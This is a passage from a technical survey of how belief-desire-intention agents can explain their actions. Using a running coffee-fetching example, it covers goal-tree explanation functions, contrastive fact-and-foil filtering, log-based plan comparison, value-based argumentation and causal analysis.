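Four of the six factors concern where to get coffee, although the question is about a card. The function includes them because it explains every decision on the path down to the action, and fetching a card makes sense only once the agent has decided on the kitchen. A deeper tree would add more such factors. Someone who already knows why Jo chose the kitchen needs only `ownCard` and the preference for it over a borrowed card. Asking a question that names the alternative can narrow the explanation to roughly these two factors.

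The definition excludes any precondition that another action in the trace had brought about, provided that the tree guarantees the order of the two actions. For instance, getting coffee at the shop requires being at the shop, but the agent had walked there, so "I was at the shop" adds nothing to the explanation. The definition keeps the precondition of having money because no action in the tree brings it about.

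Winikoff also narrowed which choices can appear in an explanation. Suppose someone asks why the agent used the kitchen machine. Because the agent dealt with the card first, the 2018 function searches that branch too and includes the reason Jo used their own card and not a colleague's. The 2026 function considers only choices above that action in the tree, which excludes the choice of card. This seems right, since the machine would have worked with either card.

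The factors no longer include links or failed attempts. For the card, the 2018 rules would add a seventh factor, that the agent needed the card to use the machine. Most people would probably give this reason first. A visitor who doesn't know how the machine works could read all six factors in the new answer and still have to guess it from `staffCardAvailable`. However, when Winikoff and colleagues asked people to rank explanations, people did not prefer the ones with links.

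If the definition leaves out failed attempts, it works only for runs in which nothing goes wrong. If we apply it unchanged to the walk to Ann's office and then the shop, it collects the precondition of every action before the walk to the shop. One of these is the precondition of `getPod`, that Ann is in, which turned out to be false. If the explainer also uses the agent's beliefs from its first choice, when the office was open, the last line of the definition adds a preference for the shop over the office. The explanation would then be that Ann was in and the agent preferred the shop, and both claims are false.

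### How long the computation takes

In the 2018 version, finding the desires only requires climbing from X to the root, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes if the tree is reasonably balanced. Finding all the links requires comparing pairs of nodes, so the work can grow with the square of the number of nodes. But links depend only on the tree, so a program can compute them once, before the agent runs. To answer a single question, the program only needs to compare X with the nodes that might come after it.

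The third part is collecting beliefs and preferences. At each node, the function compares the names beneath that node with the names in the trace. In the worst case, the work at each node takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so the total time is again quadratic.

In practice this is fast enough. On an ordinary desktop computer, an unoptimised Haskell prototype found the beliefs and preferences in under a tenth of a second for artificial trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes. The tree in the real application has only 57 nodes.

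By 2021, Winikoff and colleagues had an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of nodes. The earlier function takes quadratic time because it searches the same lower branches again for each node above them. A program could instead go through the tree once from the bottom up and mark every node that contains something the agent did before X. Each relevance test would then take a single lookup.

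### Missing and untidy postconditions

The function's speed is less of a concern than the quality of the descriptions it works from. AgentSpeak programs don't state what actions achieve, so someone has to add this by hand, and omissions change the function's answers.

In Winikoff and colleagues' coffee example, their program's answer to "why did you pay at the shop?" includes the link "I needed to pay shop in order to getCoffee shop". But the printed coffee tree gives `pay(shop)` no postcondition, so by the definition there should be no link. The program may have used a fuller tree than the printed one. Adding `havePaid` to the postconditions of paying and the preconditions of getting the coffee would produce the link.

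Adding facts to a postcondition can also remove a link. Suppose that paying achieves both `havePaid` and `haveReceipt`. The definition requires *everything* in the postcondition to appear in the later precondition, and Jo doesn't need a receipt to get coffee, so the link between paying and getting coffee disappears. The explanation gets worse even though the action is described more accurately. It would be more sensible to require only that the postcondition and the precondition share a fact.

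A missing postcondition can also make an explanation longer. If nobody recorded that walking to the shop puts Jo at the shop, the 2026 filter does not remove "I was at the shop", so the answer includes this true but redundant statement.

In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues compute explanations directly from the execution of AgentSpeak programs. Their explainer uses preconditions and postconditions only where the programmer has provided them. They argue that missing conditions may make an explanation less specific or add unnecessary factors to it, but will not make it false.

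One detail of their procedure falls short of this. AgentSpeaX allows preconditions that contain "or", and filters them one alternative at a time. Suppose the kitchen machine accepts either a card, or coins if the coin slot works. Jo has fetched a card, so the procedure deletes "has a card" from the first alternative, which is then empty and gets discarded. Only the second alternative remains, so the explainer reports that Jo had coins and that the coin slot worked, which Jo may never have believed. The procedure should stop as soon as one alternative is fully satisfied, because nothing is then left to explain. The coffee tree avoids the problem because its preconditions never contain "or".

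### Earlier actions that had nothing to do with it

The 2018 version treats every action before X as one that could have affected X. This is a reasonable guess when the agent has one errand, but less so when it has several. Suppose Jo's agent has to get coffee and print some slides, in either order, and prints the slides first. If someone asks why it went to the shop, the function enters the printing branch, because the agent had already worked on it, and collects the fact that the printer had paper. The 2026 version also collects this fact, since it includes the preconditions of all earlier actions.

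AgentSpeaX collects only the precondition of the action in question and the conditions of the plans that contain it. This excludes the printer, but also some useful facts. If the question is why Jo used the kitchen machine, the filter removes "I had a card in my hand" because an earlier step, fetching the card, made it true. AgentSpeaX also ignores the preconditions of that earlier step, so it leaves out the fact that Jo owned a card. The only fact it keeps about the card is the general condition that one was available.

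### Beliefs that change after the choice

Ann may come back while Jo is walking to the shop. If someone then asks Jo's agent at the counter why it is paying for coffee, "Ann was out" is a correct reason, because the agent believed it when it chose the shop. But anyone who has just seen Ann at her desk will think the answer is wrong.

Winikoff and colleagues deal with this in AgentSpeaX by attaching a time to each factor. A plan's condition gets the time when the agent selected the plan, and an action's precondition gets the time when the agent performed the action. The explainer can then answer that Ann was out *when the agent chose*. The agent's second choice, made after the failed trip to her office, has its own time and beliefs, so the explainer correctly reports that Ann's office was closed by then.

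The times also distinguish repeated actions. For example, a question about a cleaning robot that checks one location after another for rubbish has to give a time as well as an action. So far, the part that computes the explanations has been built, and for the robot example the records of its run were translated into the required format by hand.

AgentSpeaX also differs from the goal tree in which desires it reports. It cites the trigger of each plan that led to the action. For Jo's walk to the shop, that is the goal `getCoffee`, which the tree versions remove because it is a choice. The answer therefore includes "I wanted coffee" rather than "I wanted coffee from the shop". This avoids the problem of plans without names, but it means citing a goal that every option shares.

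Desires can also change after an action. A firefighter might walk up to a burning house to put out the fire, see a victim when he gets there, and carry her out instead. It's true that he went to the house to put out the fire, but someone who hears only that may think he hadn't noticed the victim. It helps to add that putting out the fire was his aim when he set out.

None of the versions has a factor for commitment. Suppose Ann returns while Jo is halfway to the shop, and Jo hears about it but keeps walking. The function can explain Jo's original choice, but it can't produce "I had already decided" as a reason for continuing.

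### Preferences that the function takes for granted

The function adds a preference whenever the agent took one open option over another, without checking that a preference determined the choice. The 2018 version assumes that the agent has consistent valuings for all of its options. If the agent was indifferent and picked at random, the function would still add a preference. It would also attribute the meal-serving robot's choice after a failure to a preference among the untried meals, although the robot no longer consults its user's values at that point.

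Consistency matters because listeners use an agent's preferences to predict what it will do next. An agent with circular preferences might, in the same circumstances, choose the shop over the kitchen, the kitchen over Ann's office, and Ann's office over the shop. Each explanation would look fine by itself, but a listener who had heard the first two would wrongly expect the agent to choose the shop over Ann's office.

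It's also easy to mistake a condition for a preference. To illustrate their factors, Winikoff and colleagues imagine that the cleaning robot picked up some rubbish partly because it preferred taking it to the bin over continuing to explore. But in the program they then analyse, the plan for continuing to explore requires that no rubbish be at the robot's location. Once the robot has seen rubbish, that plan is unavailable, so the robot isn't choosing between the two. By their own rules, the explanation should cite the rubbish and no valuing.

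They leave open where a preference comes from, though they allow that it could come from the order of the plans in the file. For Jason programs they are stricter and report a valuing only if the programmer has supplied separate information about preferences. The stricter rule is better for any agent. The explainer should add a valuing only if the agent's records show that it compared the options. Otherwise it should report that both options were open and that the agent took the first one it found.

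## Explaining why one action was taken rather than another

The full answer about Jo's staff card had six factors, most of them about the kitchen. When someone names an alternative, as in "why did you get your own card instead of borrowing one?", the answer only has to explain the difference between the two actions.

### Fact and foil

A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is the alternative the questioner has in mind. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2019) calls P the fact and Q the foil, using the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms.

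Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses a famine in India to show why the foil matters. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not. The Indian government's failure to store enough food, another cause of the same famine, might explain that.

On Lipton's account, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. He illustrates this with the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains his choice if Oxford didn't invite him. If both did, the Monash invitation is still a cause of his trip, but it no longer explains why he went there rather than to Oxford. Lewis had proposed a looser rule, which requires only a cause of P that would not have been a cause of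 Q. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation satisfies this rule even if Oxford also invited Lewis. Similarly, "I could get a card" doesn't explain why an agent chose the kitchen over the shop if it also had money to spend at the shop.

People often leave the foil unstated. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door may wonder why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open it for her. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed but, as Miller points out, a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that as well.

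Most of the researchers Miller reviews think every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but may ask a plain "why P?" out of curiosity about how P fits into the world. A visitor who is just curious about Jo's agent may want a full explanation, and a system that assumes a foil would leave out parts of it.

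Van Bouwel and Weber also distinguish three things a question can compare. "Why did you go to the shop rather than the kitchen?" compares two options for one agent. "Why did you go to the shop when Ann's agent went to the kitchen?" compares two agents, and "Why did you go to the shop today but the kitchen last week?" compares two times. In the last two questions, both events happened. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls such questions bi-factual. Answering them requires records of two runs, and the answer may be something that can't be found from either run alone, such as payday. The methods below deal only with foils that the agent didn't carry out.

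### Contrastive and hypothetical questions

Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions from hypothetical ones, though both mention something that didn't happen. A contrastive question asks why the agent did what it did, with an alternative for comparison. A hypothetical question, such as "What would you have done if Ann had been in?", asks about something the agent did not do.

The agent can answer "why the shop rather than Ann's office?" from its records, which show that Ann was out. To answer "what if Ann had been in?", it has to make the choice again with that belief changed. Its records may not determine the result, because it never had to compare Ann's coffee with the shop's. It would need its full preference relation, not just the preferences it used that day. Winikoff leaves "what if?" questions for later work, along with questions about what would have to change for the agent to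 behave differently.

### Using the foil as a filter

In his 2026 method, Winikoff treats the foil as a filter on the full explanation. The agent still explains why it did X, but leaves out whatever has no bearing on why it didn't do the foil, F. The filter makes four changes:

- It drops desires for goals that are above both X and F in the tree.
- It drops the conditions of nodes that are above both.
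- It drops choices the agent made higher up, but keeps the choice at the closest node above both X and F, where the path to one separates from the path to the other. It also keeps any choices between that node and X.
- It drops the preconditions of actions before X, but keeps those of X itself.

Winikoff justifies the last change with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who asks about X implies that X was the first thing that surprised them, so they presumably don't need an explanation of the earlier steps. The change also removes the unneeded mention of printer paper from the explanation of Jo's trip to the shop.

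Put together, and using K again for the option the agent took at a choice and M for any other, the definition is:

```
E(X/F) = {D:N         : N is above X but not F, and is not a choice}
       ∪ {B:filter(X)}
       ∪ {B:cond(N)   : N is X, or is above X but not F}
       ∪ {B:¬cond(M)  : M was closed, at a choice in S}
       ∪ {V:M < K     : M was open, at a choice in S}

S = the choices above X but not F, plus the closest node above both
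```

As before, the last two lines apply in full only at `one` nodes.

Take the question "why did you get your own card instead of borrowing one?" The closest node above both actions is `getStaffCard`. The filter treats the six factors as follows:

| Factor | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D: `getKitchenCoffee` | goes | this goal is above both ways of getting a card |
| B: `ownCard` | stays | it is the condition of the action itself |
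| B: `staffCardAvailable` | goes | it is the condition of a node above both |
| B: `¬AnnInOffice` | goes | it concerns the earlier choice of where to get coffee |
| V: `getOthersCard` < `getOwnCard` | stays | it concerns the choice between the two cards |
| V: `getShopCoffee` < `getKitchenCoffee` | goes | it concerns the earlier choice of where to get coffee |

The agent can now say "I had my own card, and I preferred using it to borrowing one." Lipton's rule would leave only the preference, because a colleague's card was also available. Owning a card doesn't explain the choice, just as an invitation from Monash doesn't explain going there rather than to Oxford if Oxford also sent one. But keeping `ownCard` does little harm, and it helps a listener who didn't know that Jo had a card.

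### Where the filter removes too little

The filter works less well for choices near the top of the tree. Suppose the agent has money and can get a staff card, Ann is out, and someone asks why it went to the shop rather than the kitchen. The closest node above both is `getCoffee`, the root, so there is nothing higher up to remove. The answer has the same four factors as the full explanation under the 2026 rules: the agent wanted coffee from the shop, it had money, Ann was out, and it preferred the shop to the kitchen.

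The answer is the same if the question is why the agent went to the shop rather than Ann's office. At a `one` node, the function collects a factor for every option the agent passed over, whichever of them the questioner named. The answer about the kitchen includes Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the kitchen, and the answer about Ann's office includes a preference for the shop's coffee over the kitchen's. This conflicts with Lipton's point that different foils call for different explanations.

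This should be easy to fix. At the closest node above both actions, the function could consider only the option that leads to the foil. Someone who asked about the kitchen would then hear only about the preference, and someone who asked about Ann's office would hear only that she was out.

Winikoff already does something similar for `sone` nodes, where the agent takes the first option that works. Suppose the options are kitchen, office and shop, in that order, and the agent chose the shop because no staff card was available for the kitchen and Ann was not in her office. If the foil is Ann's office, the function omits the missing card, because the kitchen comes before the office in the list. If the agent had chosen the kitchen and the foil were the shop, the function would include no failed conditions, which is right because the agent never considered the shop.

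### Valid and unstated foils

Some foils make no sense. The question "Why did you walk to the shop instead of picking up a coffee pod?" is odd because picking up a pod was never an alternative to setting out for the shop. Lipton requires the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. For Winikoff, a valid foil is something the agent didn't do but could have done in place of the action it took.

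Checking this directly would mean searching through all the runs the agent could have had, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the tree. F is a valid foil for X if the closest node above both is a choice and each could be the first action of its option at that node. The valid foils for `getOwnCard` are therefore borrowing a card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. The two walks count because getting a card is the first step towards kitchen coffee, so it is the first sign an onlooker would see of the agent's decision to use the kitchen.

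The test is a little too strict for ordinary conversation. `goto(kitchen)` is not a valid foil for `goto(shop)`, because Jo has to get a card before walking to the kitchen, but "why did you go to the shop and not the kitchen?" is still a sensible question. A program could accept the question by treating `goto(kitchen)` as a reference to the whole kitchen option. The filter would give the same answer for any step of that option.

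The test is too lenient after a failed attempt. If the agent walks to Ann's office, finds her gone and goes to the shop, `goto(office)` still counts as a valid foil for `goto(shop)`, even though the agent did both. The natural reply is "I tried Ann's office first", which the 2026 factors cannot express.

If the user names no foil, the function finds the contrastive explanation for every valid foil and takes the union, so it drops a factor only if that factor is irrelevant to all of them. This is a cautious way to answer someone who hasn't said what puzzles them, but it doesn't always shorten the explanation. For "why did you get your own card?", the explanation includes all six factors, because walking to the shop is one of the valid foils and explaining why the agent didn't do that requires everything about the kitchen.

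The result depends on the order of the steps. If Jo's agent walked to the kitchen before getting a card, the walk would be the first sign that it had chosen the kitchen. Borrowing would then be the only valid foil for `getOwnCard`, and the answer would have two factors even if the user named no foil.

Some actions have no valid foil. For example, `pay(shop)` is never the first step of an option, so the union runs over an empty set and the answer to "why did you pay at the shop?" is empty. In such cases, a working program would have to give the full explanation or treat the question as "why did you go to the shop?"

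### How much shorter the answers get

Winikoff measured the saving on 1,000 random goal trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and a maximum depth of 5, and each goal had two to five children. Above the maximum depth, every node except the root had an even chance of being an action. He based these settings on the pancake-making robot's tree, which has a depth of 4. He allowed an extra level because his random trees had to alternate strictly between choices and sets of steps, and the pancake tree does not.

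For each action in each tree, his program generated a run that included the action, then compared the length of the full explanation with that of the contrastive explanation for every valid foil. Once full explanations exceeded ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant, so the difference in length kept growing. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two existing trees from an agent programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

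This is expected, given how the filter works. A deeper tree adds goals and choices above the action, and a longer run adds earlier actions with their own preconditions. The foil removes most of these. What remains depends largely on how many options the agent had where the fact and foil separate, which was never more than five in these trees.

The reduction in length is probably somewhat smaller for real agents. The random actions have preconditions but no postconditions, so no action could bring about a later one's precondition, and the program could never drop a precondition for that reason. This makes the full explanations longer than they need to be. The test also measures only length, and when Winikoff showed both kinds of explanation to people, they did not always prefer the shorter one.

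### Comparing two plans in the log

*Ex-Plan*, by Curtis Davies and Babak Esfandiari, answers contrastive questions without a goal tree. It compares the plan the agent used with a plan that would have produced the foil, then searches the log for the event that ruled the other plan out. Their main example is the household robot, which has reached the fridge and ordered more beer. Its owner asks why it did that instead of getting a beer out. The two plans serve the same goal but have different conditions:

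| Plan | What the robot must believe |
|---|---|
| Fetch a beer | it is at the fridge, there is beer in the fridge, and it isn't holding a beer |
| Order beer | it is at the fridge, and there is no beer in the fridge |

The method has four steps:

1. **Find the plan behind the fact.** If the log links the action to a plan, the program uses that link. Otherwise, it searches backwards for the latest plan selection that belongs to the same intention. Here it finds the plan for ordering beer.

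2. **Find a plan that would have produced the foil.** The program looks for plans that include getting a beer among their steps. If there are several, it picks the one whose trigger and conditions are most similar to those of the plan the agent used, on the assumption that the user has a close alternative in mind. Here there is only the plan for fetching a beer.

3. **List the conditions that only the foil's plan requires.** Davies and Esfandiari give one, that there is beer in the fridge.

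4. **Find the event that made each condition fail.** The program searches backwards from the moment the agent selected its plan. Here it finds the removal of the belief that there was beer in the fridge.

The output is a short sequence of events: the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge, selected the plan for ordering, and placed the order.

The third step should produce two conditions, since only the plan for fetching requires the robot not to be holding a beer. The error makes no difference in this example because the robot wasn't holding one, so the condition was met and no event made it fail.

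However, such an event may also be missing because a condition was *never* met. Suppose Jo's agent has never known whether Ann was in, and someone asks why it didn't go to her office. The log records no moment when the agent stopped believing she was there, so the fourth step finds nothing, even though going to her office was never an option. The program could tell the two situations apart by reconstructing what the agent believed when it made the choice.

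Davies and Esfandiari also try the method on a self-driving car that turns left at an intersection where it usually turns right. The method traces the change to the removal of the car's belief that its chosen route was to the right, which was a condition for turning right. This is correct, but a passenger would want to know that the route changed because of a report of heavy traffic. The program stops at the removal if the log only lists events, but it can look further back for the plan that changed the belief if the log also records which intention each event belongs to.

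In another example, a cleaning robot skips the dining room and cleans the kitchen. The program reports two failed conditions: the dining room was no longer next on the robot's list, and it had heavy foot traffic. The list changed because of the traffic, so a person would probably mention only the traffic.

### A missing condition or the event that removed it

Davies and Esfandiari compare their output with what they think Winikoff's method would give for the beer question. They expect the full explanation to contain four factors: the goal of getting the owner a beer, being at the fridge, not holding a beer, and the fridge having no beer. They expect only the last to remain after filtering. Both explanations would give the same missing condition, and *Ex-Plan*'s would add when and how it came to be missing.

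For an owner who only wants a drink, "there was no beer in the fridge" is enough. Someone who had filled the fridge an hour earlier would find it more useful to know that the robot set off believing there was beer and dropped that belief only when it reached the fridge. This tells the owner that either somebody took the beer or the robot failed to see it.

Winikoff's filter would leave more than this in the explanation, because it compares the positions of nodes in the tree and not the contents of their conditions. The option of ordering beer has the condition that the robot is at the fridge and the fridge is empty. Since that option is not above the foil, its whole condition stays in the explanation, including being at the fridge, which fetching a beer also requires. *Ex-Plan* removes the shared part by comparing the conditions. Winikoff's function could do the same after applying its own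 filter, which would bring its answer closer to what Davies and Esfandiari expect.

### When both options were open

*Ex-Plan* handles the question about Jo's card less well. The plan the agent used requires Jo to own a card, and the plan for borrowing requires an available colleague. A colleague was available, so the program has no event to report that ruled out borrowing. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this limit. If both plans were open, the choice depended on how the interpreter selects plans, and explaining it would require the log to include the reason for the selection.

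Valuings explain why an agent took one action rather than another. Winikoff's function returns the explanation that the agent preferred its own card to a borrowed one, the only factor that distinguishes the two options. This explanation is true only if the agent compared the options, which an agent using Jason's default plan-selection rule doesn't do.

An older system handles that kind of agent better. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, adapts an idea from Ko and Myers, whose Whyline software let programmers pick a step in a program's run and ask why it did or didn't happen. Programmers using Alice, one of the languages it supported, found bugs eight times faster with it. Winikoff's version lets the programmer of an AgentSpeak agent ask why the agent did something or believed something, and why it didn't. There are three possible answers to "why didn't you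 do S?", apart from "I did":

- the conditions of the plan containing S did not hold;
- the agent started that plan, but it failed before reaching S;
- an earlier plan in the file succeeded, so the agent never got to the one containing S.

If Jo's agent used the default rule, the last of these explanations for not borrowing a card would be correct. It involves no preference, and the programmer can see from it exactly what to change.

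The system explains a step by citing the closest earlier point at which things could have gone differently, and the programmer can then ask about that answer. In Winikoff's example, an agent that collects coloured blocks tries to pick up a blue block while already holding another block. The programmer asks why and learns that the plan's condition was true, including the part about not holding a block. By asking two more questions, the programmer learns that this part had been true since the start of the run, even though the agent had been picking up blocks all along. The condition checks only that the agent isn't holding the block it is about to pick up, when it should check that the agent isn't holding any block.

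Miller cites this system as an example of one that accepts contrastive questions but doesn't give contrastive explanations. A programmer can use it to find out why the agent didn't do S, but it doesn't identify the difference between S and what the agent did. That matters less to a programmer who is debugging and can keep asking questions than to a user who wants one short answer.

### Why one goal and not another

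All of these methods explain how an agent pursued a goal, not why it took up that goal and postponed another. Jo's tree starts from getting coffee, so it can't be used to answer "why were you getting coffee instead of finishing your slides?" *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents* (Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2023) addresses this kind of question. Its agents select goals in four phases, and a goal's status shows how far it has advanced through them. An explanation is a set of beliefs that accounts for why a goal has one status (the fact) rather than another it might have had (the foil).

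An earlier dissertation on the same problem, Jasinski's *Geração de explicações contrastivas para seleção de objetivos em agentes BDI* (2022), applies this to a cleaning robot. A user can ask why the goal of mopping a certain square is still "active" instead of "executive", a more advanced status. The dissertation also covers Van Bouwel and Weber's other two comparisons, so the user can ask why the robot has advanced its goal of sweeping one square but not its goal of mopping another, or why it was not ready to replace its mop earlier but was ready later. The method produces several possible explanations for each question, and a further procedure has to choose one and put it into words.

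## Deriving reasons by argumentation and by causal analysis

"I preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's" gives the result of a comparison but omits the reasons for choosing the kitchen's. Someone who thinks that Jo's agent wastes money may want to know whether it considered the price. Researchers in argumentation treat a choice like this as a debate, in which the agent proposes an action, considers the objections and acts if the proposal survives them. Other researchers look for the earlier events that caused the agent to act. Both approaches can produce reasons for Jo's trip to the shop, which differ somewhat from those derived from the goal tree.

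### Proposing an action

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, use a pattern of argument with five parts. Jo's case for the shop fits it like this:

| Part | Jo's case |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Jo has money and no coffee |
| Action | get coffee from the shop |
| Result | Jo has very good coffee and less money |
| Goal | having very good coffee |
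| Value | quality |

The goal is only part of the result, because an action changes many things and the agent wants only some of them. For example, Jo's action leaves Jo with less money, but that isn't part of the goal. The value makes the goal worth reaching.

Such an argument is presumptive, meaning it justifies the action until someone finds a good objection. The pattern also has a negative form, for arguing against an action because it would harm a value.

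To let a program generate these arguments, Atkinson and Bench-Capon model the world as a set of states. In each state q, every agent does something, and their individual actions make up a joint action j. An argument for the agent's own part of j requires three things:

```
τ(q, j) = r             doing j in state q leads to state r
p ∉ π(q) and p ∈ π(r)   the goal p is false in q and true in r
δ(q, r, v) = +          going from q to r promotes the value v
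```

Here π(q) is the set of facts true in q, and v must be one of the agent's values. The function δ labels each change of state as promoting (+), demoting (−) or not affecting (=) each value. It applies to changes because, as *States, goals and values* points out, reaching a state with $100 promotes wealth only if one had less before. Getting free coffee therefore doesn't promote thrift, since Jo has the same amount of money afterwards. Thrift can still support choosing the kitchen through the negative form, as a way to get coffee without spending money.

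### Seventeen questions for a critic

Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 critical questions that can challenge such an argument, and sort them by the stage of reasoning at which they come up:

| Stage | Questions, with their original numbers |
|---|---|
| Setting up the problem | Would the action have this result (2)? Would the result include the goal (3)? Does the goal promote the value (4)? Are the circumstances (12), action (13), result (14) and goal (15) possible at all? Is the value legitimate (16)? |
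| Establishing the facts | Are the circumstances really like this (1)? Will other agents do their part (17)? |
| Choosing an action | Could another action bring about the same result (5), goal (6) or value (7)? Does the action have a side effect that harms this value (8) or another one (9)? Does it promote another value too (10)? Does it rule out an action that would promote another value (11)? |

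Most of these questions have simple formal versions. For question 9, a program searches for a value w other than v such that δ(q, r, w) = −.

Question 17 arises because the outcome can depend on what others do. Jo's failed trip to Ann's office, for example, depended on Ann staying there. Question 10 challenges the reason for an action rather than the action itself. If the walk to the shop also promotes Jo's health, a critic can ask whether Jo is really going for the coffee. Davidson raised the same problem about the man at the gym.

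Two people who agree on the setup and the facts will generate the same arguments, but they can still disagree about what to do if they rank the values differently.

### When an objection succeeds

Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, distinguishes attacking an argument from defeating it. Each argument has one value, and an *audience* is a ranking of the values. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's. An attack between two arguments with the same value therefore succeeds. Bench-Capon treats facts as a value that every audience must rank highest, because denying a fact is wishful thinking.

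To find which arguments an audience should accept, a program accepts every argument that no other argument defeats, discards those that the accepted arguments defeat, and repeats with what remains. This gives a single answer as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

In Bench-Capon's main example, a moral dilemma, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. The first argument is that he may do this to save his life. Two more arguments are based on property: the second is that he infringed Carla's rights, and the third is that he doesn't infringe them if he compensates her. An audience that ranks life above property accepts the first argument because the second fails to defeat it. An audience that ranks property higher also accepts the first argument, because the third defeats the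 second. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if only some do.

### The coffee choice as arguments

Suppose that Jo has money and a staff card, Ann is out, and distance doesn't matter. The debate about where to get coffee then has five arguments:

| Name | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | get very good coffee from the shop | quality | Kitchen, Office |
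| Kitchen | get coffee from the kitchen and avoid spending | thrift | Shop, Office |
| Office | get good coffee from Ann's machine | quality | Shop, Kitchen |
| Price | buying coffee at the shop costs money | thrift | Shop |
| Absence | Ann is out | fact | Office |

The three proposals attack one another because Jo can carry out only one of them. Price is an objection from question 9, and Absence is one from question 1.

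If Jo ranks quality above thrift, the procedure first accepts Price and Absence, which nothing attacks. Absence defeats Office. The only remaining attacks on Shop come from Kitchen and Price, and both fail because they are based on thrift. The procedure therefore accepts Shop, which defeats Kitchen. If Jo ranks thrift above quality, Price defeats Shop and the procedure accepts Kitchen.

Both rankings accept Price, so an audience can accept an objection to an action and still choose that action. An explanation can include the objection: "I went to the shop because its coffee is very good. It costs money, and the kitchen's is free, but I care more about quality than about saving. Ann's machine makes good coffee too, but she was out." A user who dislikes the expense learns that the agent considered it, and that the two of them rank quality and thrift differently. The user may be able to change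 the agent's ranking. The goal tree's answer would contain the same choice and the same fact about Ann, but would express the trade-off only as a preference for one set of annotations over another.

### Degrees, and what a value means

The method works less well if Ann is in. Shop and Office then attack each other, and both attacks succeed because both arguments are based on quality. The procedure allows either proposal but not both, and can't choose between them. Bench-Capon regards a circle like this as a sign of flawed reasoning. Here the flaw is that the label + doesn't show how much an option promotes a value, so it treats good and very good coffee alike.

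Limiting each argument to one value is also awkward, since Ann's coffee is both good and free. *Preference-based argumentation* extends Bench-Capon's theory to arguments that promote several values.

van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, can compare degrees. They use the word *perspective* for anything that orders outcomes, such as price, comfort or an agent's overall preferences. One perspective can influence another positively or negatively. In their example, someone is choosing between houses that cost $150,000 and $200,000:

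1. The $200,000 house ranks higher on purchase price.
2. Purchase price positively influences costs, so this house also ranks higher on costs.
3. Costs negatively influence the buyer's preferences, which is a reason to prefer the $150,000 house.

By the same steps, Jo has a reason to prefer the shop's coffee to Ann's, because it ranks higher on quality, and a reason to prefer Ann's, because it is cheaper. A ranking of values then settles the conflict, much as in Bench-Capon's method. Steps 2 and 3 hold only by default, so a critic can dispute them. For example, one buyer may think that a central location makes a house fun, while another finds it fun to live near nature. Van der Weide and colleagues object that under the earlier scheme people can say that a goal promotes fun but cannot argue about what fun consists of.

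*States, goals and values* later addressed part of this problem by replacing the labels with rules for when a change promotes or demotes a value. In one of its examples, Jane and Mary can each take a better job in Australia and live apart from their partners. Both value happiness, but under Jane's rules success promotes it, while under Mary's rules separation demotes it. Jane goes, and Mary stays if she puts happiness before money. Giving "happiness" as the reason for both choices would be correct but would not explain why they differ.

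The 2007 scheme is also limited to the immediate results of an action. Walking to the shop doesn't improve Jo's coffee, so the scheme gives no argument for the walk unless "get coffee from the shop" counts as a single action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Taking the Long View* extends the scheme to later consequences, and *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) applies arguments about values to sequences of actions. The goal tree already covers steps like the walk with its desires and preparatory links.

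### Justifying a choice and explaining it

An argument can justify an action that the agent took for a different reason. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use publicly describable states partly to avoid relying on beliefs and desires, which are private to an agent. This is sensible for a debate about what to do, but the same method could produce a persuasive argument for the shop even when a Jason agent simply took the first usable plan in its file.

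The arguments are a faithful explanation only if the agent used them, or an equivalent calculation, to choose. *States, goals and values* describes how an agent could do this by finding the actions that promote one of its values, treating them as candidate intentions, raising objections with the critical questions and choosing according to its ranking. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) also ties the arguments to a particular agent by constructing them from the agent's formal definition. It uses one set of arguments to justify the action and another to justify the agent's view of the situation.

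### Tracing an action to its causes

Causal analysis starts from the history of what happened. Rostamigiv and Khan (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, use the situation calculus, a logic in which every change results from a named action and a situation is the sequence of actions so far. They take an effect that was false at the start of the history and true at the end, and identify its causes as follows:

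- An action is a cause if it made the effect true and no later action made it false again.
- An earlier action is an indirect cause if it brought about a precondition of that action, or a condition that the action needed to have this effect.
- The same rule applies to the earlier actions in turn.

If Jo fetches a card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee, getting coffee is the direct cause of having it. Fetching the card and walking are indirect causes, because getting coffee from the machine required both. Printing slides on the way is not a cause. The causal test therefore avoids a problem with Winikoff's goal-tree function, which includes the printer's paper in a full explanation of a later trip for coffee.

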